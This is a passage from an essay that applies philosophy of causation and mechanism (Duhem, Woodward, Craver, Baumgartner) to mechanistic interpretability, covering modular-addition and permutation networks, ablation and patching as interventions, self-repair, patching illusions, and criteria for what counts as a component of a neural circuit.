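They also fitted both formulas to all 205,379 scores of the constant-attention network, after reducing its embeddings to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance on each of three circles, and the Clock formula about 75%.

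This is as good a crucial experiment as the field has. Both mechanisms involve the circles and produce the correct answers, but the tests measure something on which their predictions differ, and the results are far apart. The Clock failed as an account of the constant-attention network but held up as an account of the other. Zhong and colleagues thus refuted the generalisation that networks trained on this task use the Clock. When they varied network width and attention strength, the networks switched sharply between the two algorithms.

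Nanda and colleagues had, in effect, already collected evidence against the Pizza in their own network. If a network followed the Pizza formula perfectly, the Clock formula could explain at most 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance in its scores. This limit is the square of the extra factor's average (4/π²) divided by the average of its square (1/2). In their network, the Clock formula explained 95%, whereas the circles and the ablations would have looked much the same in a Pizza network. The 95% therefore became more informative once the Pizza was proposed as a rival.

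The winning accounts left something unexplained in both networks. The Clock formula gives every correct answer the same score, but when Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the learned-attention network, the scores varied with a + b. They suggest that the last step is imprecise, which amounts to blaming an auxiliary assumption. In the constant-attention network, they found three more circles that would help with the nearly opposite pairs, but these circles contribute little to the final predictions. On their own, they reach an accuracy of only 16.7%, compared with 99.7% for the main three.

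### One algorithm or two

Zhong and colleagues also found further rivals to Clock and Pizza, in networks that arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves. Circles are still the usual finding. *Beyond Neural Collapse (2026)* calls them a robust regularity across studies of modular addition and uses them as evidence against the theory of neural collapse. That theory predicts that the learned geometry has P − 1 dimensions for P possible answers, whereas a circle has two. Observing a circle is therefore crucial for testing neural collapse, but it doesn't help decide between Clock and Pizza.

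*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks (2025)* argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine any number below 15. Each remainder narrows the number down to an evenly spaced set, called a coset, and the two sets have one member in common. The modulus 59 is prime, so it can't be split into smaller factors like this. But the response of a neuron with frequency 15 repeats every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 numbers, so a neuron that responds strongly to a also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4. Together, the neurons of each frequency favour one roughly evenly spaced set of answers, and the correct answer is the one these sets have in common.

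The paper tests this on one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks and finds the pattern there as well as in a Clock network, "despite their low level differences". Those differences remain, so the earlier experiment still stands. The two networks respond differently to changes in their inputs, however they are described. The new account covers both mechanisms at a level where this difference doesn't matter. No experiment could decide between "two algorithms" and "one algorithm carried out in two ways", because the two descriptions predict the same measurements. Which is better depends on what someone wants to explain. Explaining why the constant-attention network struggles with nearly opposite pairs, for example, requires the Pizza account.

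In modular multiplication, an apparent rival mechanism turned out to be an artifact of the analysis. Earlier researchers had found nearly all frequencies present in networks that multiply, which suggested an algorithm unlike the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock (2026)* reports that the many frequencies came from using the Fourier transform that suits addition. For a prime p, every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of some fixed number. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding the exponents, known as discrete logarithms. With the transform that matches ordering the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons formed clear groups. The network adds exponents much as other networks add numbers. This was a genuine test, because a different algorithm would have given no reason to expect so few frequencies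 in the new transform.

### Multiplying permutations

A harder dispute concerns networks that combine permutations. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, where every element has an inverse. The group S₅ consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and the product ab means doing b and then a. Because the order matters, numbers on a circle can't represent this group.

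*A Toy Model of Universality (2023)* builds on Nanda and colleagues' work but replaces their Fourier transform, which is specific to modular addition, with a more general tool, representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every element a of a group so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is largest when c is ab. For addition, the matrices are rotations and the score reduces to the Clock's cosine.

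In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks with one hidden layer trained on S₅ and S₆. They say the networks solve the same task with a different algorithm, one that breaks the problem up using subgroups (smaller groups inside the full one).

A simple case shows why the two accounts are difficult to separate. In S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, the permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup of 24. Its cosets sort the 120 permutations by where they send object 1. If b sends object 1 to place 3, and a sends whatever is in place 3 to place 5, then ab sends object 1 to place 5. A network could work out where ab sends each of the five objects in this way, then score every possible answer c by the number of objects it sends to the same place as ab. A network that used the most common representation of S₅,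 by 4 × 4 matrices, would give each c exactly this score minus 1. Subtracting 1 from every score doesn't change which answer wins, so even checking all the output scores can't distinguish the two accounts.

The two accounts can only be distinguished in the hidden layer. The coset account predicts that the part of a neuron's input that comes from a takes the same value for all 24 permutations in a coset. The representation account allows this but doesn't predict it, because the entries of the matrices depend on a choice of coordinates, and in most coordinates they vary within a coset. If the neurons sort permutations by coset, as Stander and colleagues report, then the coset account describes how the network works in more detail, and the evidence supports that detail. The result undermines the further claim that the network computes the scores by multiplying general matrices, but the trace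 formula remains correct for the scores, so it would be misleading to say that one side simply refuted the other.

### Where the list stays open

These networks remove several of the difficulties that Duhem's physicists faced. *Grokking as a Subspace Search (2026)*, which uses Stander and colleagues' set-up, trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs in S₅ and tests on the other 8,640. The test pairs combine the same elements in new ways, and the two sets together cover every possible input, so nobody has to guess what the network does on an untested case. Anyone with the weights can also run a new test on the same network years later, whereas Rolfe needed fresh DNA.

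A complete record also lets us ask questions whose possible answers we can list in full. Roush had the right idea, even if her example fails. For example, a change to one input either affects the scores in the same way as a change to the other, or it doesn't. The Clock implies that it generally doesn't, so the 0.99 in the constant-attention network rules out a pure Clock about as firmly as any measurement could. But this leaves the Pizza and every other algorithm that treats the two inputs alike. The fit of 99% narrows these down a lot because any competitor must give nearly the same scores, though it may reach them by other steps, as the permutations show.

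Duhem's argument was that researchers may not have thought of every possible explanation, and having a complete record of a network does not remove that problem. When Nanda and colleagues published the Clock, anyone could have trained a constant-attention network and read off every number in it, but somebody still had to think of the Pizza. Researchers can be sure they have considered every explanation only if they fix in advance what counts as one and then search all the candidates, which they have done for very small networks. Even then, the search is complete only relative to that definition. For example, a search of every combination of ordinary frequencies for an account of modular multiplication would have missed the discrete logarithm.

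## Intervention, and what its result shows

Most of the experiments described so far change something inside a network and measure what happens to the output. Philosophers of causation have worked out what conditions such a change must meet for its result to count as evidence of a cause. The most influential account is James Woodward's interventionism.

### Woodward's definition

Woodward starts from the idea that causes are means of changing their effects. Barometer readings fall before storms, but moving the needle doesn't start a storm, because air pressure controls both. If someone lowered the reading by lowering the air pressure, a storm might well follow, but the needle wouldn't have caused it. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, therefore requires that an intervention on X can affect Y only through X.

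The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* breaks this requirement into four conditions:

1. The intervention alone fixes the value of X, so the usual causes of X no longer influence it.
2. The intervention does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Giving patients a drug breaks this condition if they recover because they expect to, whatever the pill contains.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention affects Y by another route. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before setting the needle breaks this one.
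4. All other causes of Y keep their values, except those on the path from the intervention through X to Y.

Woodward then distinguishes two kinds of causal relevance. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X alone would change Y. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while separate interventions hold all other variables in the set fixed. In his example, birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the pills would be a direct cause of thrombosis but not a total cause.

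### Ablation, patching and steering as interventions

Researchers apply this to a network by treating it as a causal graph. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), each component is a node between input and output, and each connection is a causal edge. X is usually the activation of a component, and Y a score computed from the output.

| Method | Conditions it meets | Conditions it strains |
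|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The new value completely replaces the old one (1), and nothing earlier in the run changes (4) | The old value may have carried more than the property under study (2) |
| Activation patching | The same | The two prompts may differ in more than that property (2) |
| Steering | The researcher chooses exactly what to add (3) | The old activation stays, so its usual causes still influence the total (1); the added direction may carry other properties too (2) |

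If X is the whole output of an attention head, ablation and patching meet the four conditions about as well as any experiment in science, because the software overwrites a known set of numbers and everything else changes only as a result. The conditions are harder to meet when X is a property described in words, such as the position of the first "John", because overwriting the head's output also changes whatever else that output carries, and the model's answer may depend on that instead. Researchers can reduce this risk by making smaller changes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes patching one connection as "more surgical" than patching a component, because the new activation then reaches only one of the components that read it.

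Woodward's standard for being a cause is also easy to meet. It requires only that some intervention on X would change Y, and setting almost any activation in a network to a large enough value can change the output. Woodward says we usually also want to know which interventions on X change Y, how they change it, and in what circumstances.

### Necessity and sufficiency

After an intervention, researchers often call a part of the network necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. They call it necessary if ablating it stops the behaviour. They call it sufficient if restoring its original activation brings back the behaviour after a corrupted prompt has stopped it.

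| How the parts combine | Removing A from a normal run | Restoring only A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | the behaviour stops | nothing changes |
| Either is enough | nothing changes | the behaviour returns |

A matters in both rows, but each test fails to detect it in one of them. So a part may be relevant even if one test doesn't detect it.

A successful intervention also supports only a limited conclusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a network that classifies sounds. If copying an activation from another recording raises the score for "vacuum cleaner" enough to change the classification, the paper concludes that this activation drives the result. But the activation does so only in combination with the later layers, which already turn such activations into the right answer. Whether an activation is sufficient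 always depends on what the rest of the network is doing, and whether it is necessary depends on the prompts and the replacement value.

A part can also pass both tests without explaining how the network produces the behaviour. Similarly, a television needs its fuse to show a picture, but the fuse doesn't explain how the picture is formed.

### Parts with backups

In Wang and colleagues' circuit, removing all three name movers hardly lowered the logit difference, because backup heads took over. Removing the name movers caused this response, so it lies on a path from X to Y. Condition 4 allows that, so the response doesn't make the ablation a bad intervention. The experiment correctly showed that the name movers have a small total effect on this task, but it didn't show that they do nothing in the intact network.

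Geneticists face the same problem when a second gene takes over from one they have switched off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they solve it by combining interventions. They first fix the backup gene in its inactive state, then vary the main gene and see whether the trait changes. Next, they switch off the main gene and vary the backup. The path patching that Wang and colleagues used to find the name movers similarly holds the other heads fixed.

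*The Hydra Effect* (2023), by McGrath and colleagues, found compensation of this kind in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. While the model recalled facts, the team compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer's score with the fall in that score after they ablated the layer. Ablating some layers that contributed a lot lowered the score only a little, because later layers typically restored about 70% of what was lost. The developers had not used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups.

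The study includes a small model of why ablation can mislead. Let x be a part's output, which normally equals some input u, and let a later part add f, so that the final output is y = x + f. Consider two possible rules for f:

- Erasure: f = −x, so y is always 0.
- Self-repair: f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise, so y is always u.

Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged under both rules. But under erasure x never contributes to the output, while under self-repair x normally supplies all of the output. A researcher can tell the two rules apart by measuring f in a run without the intervention, where f is −u under erasure and 0 under self-repair.

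Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this work to single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. Self-repair was common but incomplete, and it varied a lot from one input to another. Some of it came from rescaling rather than from a backup part. A language model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its scores, so if removing a head makes the stream smaller, the rescaling enlarges what is left. This alone could restore up to about 30% of a head's direct effect.

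Those experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in many newer models, layers partly cancel one another's contributions even without ablation. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated directions and −1 exact opposites. Over about 100,000 tokens, it averaged roughly −0.2 in five families of models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. The pattern was absent early in training and grew later. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed in response.

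This resembles erasure more than self-repair. Ablating a layer in such a model also removes the correction that would have followed, so the change in the output reflects only the part of the layer's contribution that would have survived. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Much of the evidence about circuits comes from GPT-2 small, which may therefore be a poor guide to what ablation measures in newer models.

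### Activations the network never produces

Any patch gives a component an activation it would not have had on that input. This is usually harmless if the network produces similar activations on other inputs, but the result is harder to interpret if no input produces anything like the patched state.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed how badly this can mislead in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which first appeared in 2023. They studied subspace patching, in which a researcher copies only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. One of their examples is a network with one input x and three hidden units:

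- unit 1 equals x, but nothing later reads it;
- unit 2 is always 0, though the output would respond to it;
- unit 3 equals x, and the output reads it.

The output is 2 × unit 2 + unit 3, which equals the input x in any unpatched run. With an input of 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 3 they are (3, 0, 3). We then patch from the second run into the first along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The difference between the runs is (2, 0, 2), and its component along that direction is (1, 1, 0), so the patched state is (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the patch had transferred the input.

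The value of x reaches the output through unit 3, which the patch never touched. The patch converted a difference in a unit that doesn't affect the output into activity in a normally silent unit, so someone who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that this direction carries x to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small's name task. They searched the MLP in layer 8 for a direction that seemed to carry the position of the names. Patching that direction had nearly half the effect of fully reversing the position information, although patching the MLP's entire output had almost none. Most of the effect disappeared when they removed the component of the direction that cannot affect later layers.

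In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can also cover explanations that everyone would accept. A network can spread one variable across many units, so a direction that mixes units with different properties isn't automatically suspect. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They have a point about the definition, but directions still need to be checked. If a direction has an effect only because of a component that later layers can't read, it is a poor candidate for the route the network normally uses.

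Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that the problem is more general. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a circle of radius r. If a researcher combines the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point, the result is √2 · r from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that patching single coordinates will eventually produce a point outside the natural region for almost any shape. They also found that three common methods moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a learned subspace.

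A clear example is a tiny network with three hidden units that answers "A" if the sum of the units is above zero. It receives two kinds of A input and two kinds of B input. The researcher calculates the average difference between the A and B activations one layer earlier and adds it to the B inputs.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
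| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both kinds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after the addition | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after the addition | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The addition changes the answer to "A" every time, but for the first kind of B input, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural input activates.

Whether an unnatural activation matters depends on the claim. Grant and colleagues regard one as harmless to many claims if the difference doesn't affect anything later in the network. In their example, the result supports the claim that adding this direction makes the network answer "A", but not that the network normally reaches "A" this way.

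A side effect can also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the tiny network with a third possible answer. The same addition then gave "A" in some contexts, but in others it gave the third answer, which the natural network would not have chosen there. Since nobody can test every context, they recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

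Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem by penalising unnatural activations during the search for a subspace. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a mild penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without reducing the success rate. In small artificial tasks, subspaces that produced more natural activations also worked better on classes left out of the search. They caution that smaller deviations make hidden pathways less likely but do not rule them out.

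Steering is especially exposed to this problem because researchers often need to add a direction at many times its usual strength. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that they need to do so because the next layer removes part of what they add. If this is right, weak steering may fail because of this correction, and steering strong enough to overcome it may put the network in states it never otherwise enters.

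### Where a fact is, and where to change it

If an intervention locates the mechanism for a behaviour, one would expect that location to be the right place to change the behaviour. Researchers assumed this about factual recall. They used activation patching with noise, called causal tracing, to trace facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower to MLPs in the middle layers. They then edited the weights there so that the model would say the tower was in Rome, and the edits worked.

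Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the assumption fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), mainly with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where the tracing effect for that fact is strongest. They found almost no such relationship. The choice of layer alone explained about 95% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results hardly improved the prediction. They then designed editing tasks to resemble tracing more closely, but even in the most favourable of these, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

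Causal tracing intervenes on activations, while editing changes weights. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) distinguishes patching, which alters one run of the network, from changing the weights, which alters every run. Causal tracing finds activations that can restore the answer in one run. An edit succeeds if it makes the network give the new answer, and it can do that by adding a stronger influence on the output while leaving the original pathway unchanged.

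Makelov and colleagues connected this result with their illusion. They showed that patching a single direction corresponds to a simple kind of weight edit used to change facts. An edit can therefore succeed through directions that are normally inactive, at a layer that contributes little to recalling the fact.

Later work suggests that locating a mechanism can still help with editing if researchers identify it by more than its effect on the answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), compared ways of choosing which components to edit in several newer models. Some methods selected components that affected the output, while another selected components that appeared to look up the fact at an intermediate step. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the question took a different form, and they made it harder to retrain the model to give the old answer. So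 Hase and colleagues' result counts against causal tracing as a guide to editing, but not against every attempt to locate a mechanism.

### A microprocessor with three behaviours

We can know that a part affects a behaviour without knowing what the part does. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

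"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports removing each of a simulated chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checking whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped some games but not others, and some of these were needed for only one game. A careless reader might conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is specialized for that game.

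By Woodward's standard, these were nearly perfect interventions, and the causal claims they support are true. If the rest of the chip were left unchanged, Donkey Kong would not start without those transistors. But no transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong. The transistors form simple circuits such as adders, which add binary digits, and the games differ in which circuits they use while starting up. Jonas and Kording call the causal relationships found this way "incredibly superficial".

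One could object that the trial was unfair and that better experiments would have revealed how the chip works. Each removal gave only three results, one for each game, and all three games use most of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording partly agree, saying that the removals could have been more informative if the processor had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step.

For example, suppose someone suspects that a group of transistors carries digits in binary addition. If so, a chip with those transistors disabled should still calculate 4 + 1 correctly, because in binary this is 100 + 001 and no column adds up to more than 1. It should get 3 + 1 wrong, because 011 + 001 requires a carry. This experiment uses the same kind of lesion as the Donkey Kong test but would reveal far more than whether the game starts. However, someone has to think of the adder first. Jonas and Kording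 say that testing the right structure would be fairly easy if there were a way to hypothesise it. Their study therefore shows only the limits of lesions made without a hypothesis about what role each part plays.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe experiments on a song region in the brains of zebra finches. Briefly silencing the region disrupts singing at once, which makes the region look indispensable. Destroying it permanently also impairs singing, but the birds recover, which shows that they can sing without it. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits that receive the region's signals, so it doesn't isolate what the region itself does.

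Ablating part of a network while it runs is like the sudden silencing, since the later layers have no chance to adapt through further training. The measured effect may overstate the part's normal contribution because the replacement disrupts later layers, or understate it because other parts compensate within the same run. Training the network further after the ablation would be closer to the permanent lesion, but it would produce a different network from the one under study.

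### Interventions aimed at roles

Hu and colleagues propose distinctions to keep researchers from claiming more than an experiment supports. The main ones largely match the four strengths of claim illustrated by the S-inhibition heads: the presence of information, causal relevance, causal role (the operation a component performs) and organisation. Hu and colleagues add that the choice of unit, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, is itself a hypothesis, and that researchers should check which parts of an explanation stay the same across conditions. Every conclusion also depends on how the researchers took their measurements.

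*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats describing what a component does and testing that description as separate steps. Hu and colleagues' advice is more practical. They say a researcher should state the operation a part is supposed to perform, then predict where and when an intervention will have effects, and which later quantities will change and which will not.

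While a mouse waits to make a movement, for example, neurons in the motor cortex of both hemispheres maintain activity that predicts the movement. Each hemisphere might maintain this activity alone, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the waiting period. So either hemisphere can maintain the activity and help restore it in the other. Either experiment alone would have shown only that silencing disturbs the activity.

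This approach helped explain one of the negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Lowering the score of the correct name seems a strange thing for a network to learn. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, in *Copy Suppression* (2023), studied the same head on ordinary text and proposed a more general role. If earlier components already predict a word that has appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score, which keeps the model from copying too confidently. Like "Donkey Kong transistor", the label "negative name mover" was misleading about the component's operation because it accurately described only its effect on one task.

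To test this, McDougall and colleagues ablated everything the head does except copy suppression, which preserved about 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The proposed role also explains part of the self-repair in the name task without a special backup system. When the name movers are removed, earlier components predict "Mary" less strongly, so the head has less to suppress and lowers the name's score by less.

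Experiments like these are strong evidence that a part has a particular role. They are much stronger evidence than the fact that ablation changes the output, because a part with a different role would probably have produced different results. But they compare only the roles that someone has thought of, and a head that suppresses copying may do something else in the remaining 23%.

Testing a role also tends to worsen the problem of unnatural states. To isolate one operation, a researcher usually must change one component of an activation and keep the rest, which can produce combinations that never occur in normal use. Removing the whole head avoids some of those combinations, but it can't separate the head's operations. A claim about a role is therefore safest when several interventions agree and at least one keeps the activations within their normal range.

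## Components of a mechanism and background conditions

A researcher can stop GPT-2 small from identifying indirect objects without altering any of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Setting the output of the final layer normalisation (the rescaling step just before the model scores each word) to zero gives every word in the vocabulary the same score. The model then no longer prefers "Mary" to "John", but it can't complete any other sentence either, so nobody calls the normalisation a component of the mechanism for indirect object identification.

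By Woodward's standard, a normalisation step is a cause of the behaviour. But it seems to lack constitutive relevance, the relation a part has to a mechanism's activity when it is a component of the mechanism and not only a cause or background condition. Wang and colleagues have no experiment that shows it lacks this relevance. They chose to search only among the attention heads and to leave normalisation steps, MLPs and embeddings alone. Philosophers have looked for a criterion that would justify such a choice.

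### Mutual manipulability

The best-known criterion comes from Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A part X, with activity φ, is a component of the mechanism for a system S's activity ψ if

1. X is a part of S,
2. some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing, and
3. some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

Both changes must be possible under the conditions relevant to the requested explanation. Craver adds that X is irrelevant if neither change is possible, which leaves open the cases where only one is possible.

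| Changing the part changes the behaviour | Changing the behaviour changes the part | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | component | a touch neuron, when a worm backs away from a tap |
| yes | no | undecided | the beating heart, when someone completes a word |
| no | yes | undecided | extra blood flow in the brain during a mental task |
| no | no | not a component | an earlobe, during the same task |

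Craver himself excluded the heart and the blood flow as components. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) conclude in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that he needs a stricter criterion than the one he now defends, because a condition that is only sufficient for being a component cannot exclude anything.

Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, say the criterion is popular partly because it fits experimental practice in the life sciences. It also fits interpretability research. Ablation and patching are bottom-up experiments, which change a part and measure the behaviour. In a top-down experiment, the researcher compares a part's activity on prompts that evoke the task with its activity on prompts that don't. Wang and colleagues' sentences with three unrelated names can serve as the second kind of prompt, because they contain no repeated name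 for a duplicate token head to detect.

Patching from a contrast sentence tests both directions at once, because the answer changes only if the head's activation differs between the two sentences and later components use the difference. Ablation with zeros tests only the bottom-up direction, which is why the connection carrying token positions in Miller and colleagues' Tracr network seemed to matter under zero ablation but not under patching. The task needs this connection but does not change it, as is also true of the heart.

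The final normalisation, however, passes the mutual manipulability test in both directions. Its output differs between a task sentence and a contrast sentence, because everything that affects the scores goes through it, and copying that output from one sentence to the other would transfer the whole answer. So the test, when applied to the step's output, counts the final normalisation as a component, although researchers leave it out.

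### Manipulations that change several things at once

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that the top-down condition asks for something impossible. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when someone touches it. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure inside them drops and their tissue collapses. For the potassium release to be a component, an intervention on the folding would have to change it. They argue that there is no such intervention:

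1. The folding consists of what the parts do, so it can't change unless at least one part changes.
2. A whole and its parts are not cause and effect.
3. So anything that changes the folding also changes some part, by a route that does not go through the folding.
4. In Woodward's sense, an intervention on the folding may affect a part only through the folding.
5. So nobody can intervene on the folding to change its parts.

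A touch is a common cause of the folding and the potassium release. Philosophers call such a manipulation fat-handed, because it changes several variables at once. If mutual manipulability is a necessary condition for being a component, as Baumgartner and Gebharter read it, then nothing has components. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, traces this objection to the criterion's reliance on a theory of causation, even though philosophers of mechanisms generally say that constitutive relevance is not causal.

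Woodward later relaxed his definition to allow manipulations that change a variable together with whatever it consists of. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that parts and wholes would then count as causes of each other, unless we also require that a cause can change before its effect does. Even with that requirement, they find the evidence too weak, because if a touch causes both the folding and the potassium release, the two will occur together whether or not one is part of the other.

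Their solution is to use the fat-handedness as evidence. Suppose researchers keep finding new ways to make the leaves fold, and every one of them also changes something in those cells. The best explanation is that the folding consists partly of what the cells do. Baumgartner and Casini defend a developed version of this idea called No De-Coupling. On this theory, a component is a member of a minimal set of parts such that every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one part in the set, however many further causes researchers consider. A set is minimal if removing any part would make it lose this property.

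The objection applies to prompts as well as plants. Changing a name in the prompt changes activations in the first layer long before the model has an answer, so it can't affect them through the model's identification of the indirect object. But No De-Coupling doesn't help much with circuits. The final residual stream is a sum of terms, which is then rescaled by a factor. Unless researchers edit the last weight matrix, they can't change the scores without changing at least one of the terms or the factor. They can also overwrite any one of these while holding the rest fixed, and can usually find a value that alters the scores. The set containing the terms and the factor is therefore minimal, so nearly every head in GPT-2 small counts as a component, along with the normalisation.

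### Causal betweenness

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, accept that nobody can intervene on a whole to change its parts. In their view, scientists who run top-down experiments intervene on the conditions that start the phenomenon. They therefore describe a phenomenon as a process from an input, ψ-in, to an output, ψ-out. In their main example, the input is a tap on a worm's head and the output is the worm's backward movement. Four results together are enough to establish that X's φ-ing is a component:

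1. When the experimenter provides the input but prevents φ, the output changes or fails to appear.
2. When she stimulates φ directly, the output appears.
3. When she provides the input and the output appears, φ occurs too.
4. The φ in the first two experiments is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as the φ in the third.

In a network, these correspond to ablating a part, activating it by patching or steering, and recording it during the task, with a check that the activations match.

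The fourth condition excludes a kind of false positive. Brushing the worm's head makes a touch neuron fire faster, and extreme artificial stimulation of that neuron can kill it, but no amount of brushing will. Steering a network at many times a direction's natural strength can produce the same kind of false positive. Patching a whole attention head with its activation from a contrast sentence is safer, because the head itself produced that activation.

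According to Craver and colleagues, these experiments work because constitutive relevance is causal betweenness, meaning that the input affects the part and the part helps to produce the output. Harinen (2014) had proposed a similar view in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*. Harinen's view implies that an important subset of the relations between levels are causal after all.

Baumgartner and Casini object that constitutive explanation has now become ordinary causal explanation. This may disappoint philosophers who wanted a separate kind of explanation, but it isn't a problem for circuit researchers. A more serious objection is that "causally between" is ambiguous. It could mean that the part lies on some causal path from input to output, or that influence actually travels through the part on some occasion.

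In a feed-forward network, the order of computation determines which parts lie on a path from input to output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the model's computation as a directed acyclic graph, whose connections never loop back. Researchers can read this graph off the network's design, whereas biologists may need years to find out which cells signal to which. But all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small lie on a path from the prompt to the scores for the next word. The design excludes only a few cases, such as the output of the last layer's heads at earlier positions, which can't affect those scores. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out which of these paths actually affect the scores.

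Baumgartner and Casini show that a part can meet all four of Craver and colleagues' conditions even though no influence travels through it. Their example is abstract, but a hypothetical attention head can have the same structure.

| Prompts | A repeated name changes the head's activation | Changing the head's activation changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | yes | no |
| Long | no | yes |

Ablation and steering succeed on the long prompts, and recording succeeds on the short ones. A researcher who pooled her results would call the head a component, although the repeated name never affects the answer through it. She could discover the mistake by patching from a contrast sentence on each prompt separately, because the patch would have no effect on any of them. All the experiments used to show that something is a component should therefore use the same prompts.

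Craver and colleagues concede that their experiments fail to identify some components, such as a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the pedal axle turns. Removing the bracket stops the bicycle, but pedalling doesn't change it and altering it can't drive the bicycle. Baumgartner and Casini reply that gravity then counts as a component too, unless components must be parts of the bicycle, and the new account no longer includes a whole to which the parts belong. This restriction is easy to restore for a network because everyone agrees which operations belong to the model. It excludes the power supply but not the normalisation, whose learned constants are as fixed and necessary as the bracket.

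### Shared heads, backups and relays

The previous token heads copy information about each token one position forward, which is useful for far more than names. They are still components of the mechanism for the name task on every account considered so far, because they carry information about "John", or about a different name in a contrast sentence, and the induction heads use this information. Similarly, a leg muscle is part of the mechanism for walking even though people also use it to kick.

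The first MLP is a harder case of the same kind. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did the task well when they removed any single MLP except this one. They left its role for later work. Its output must vary with the names, so it probably passes the test as well. It may supply something specific that the heads need, or removing it may garble every word in the sentence.

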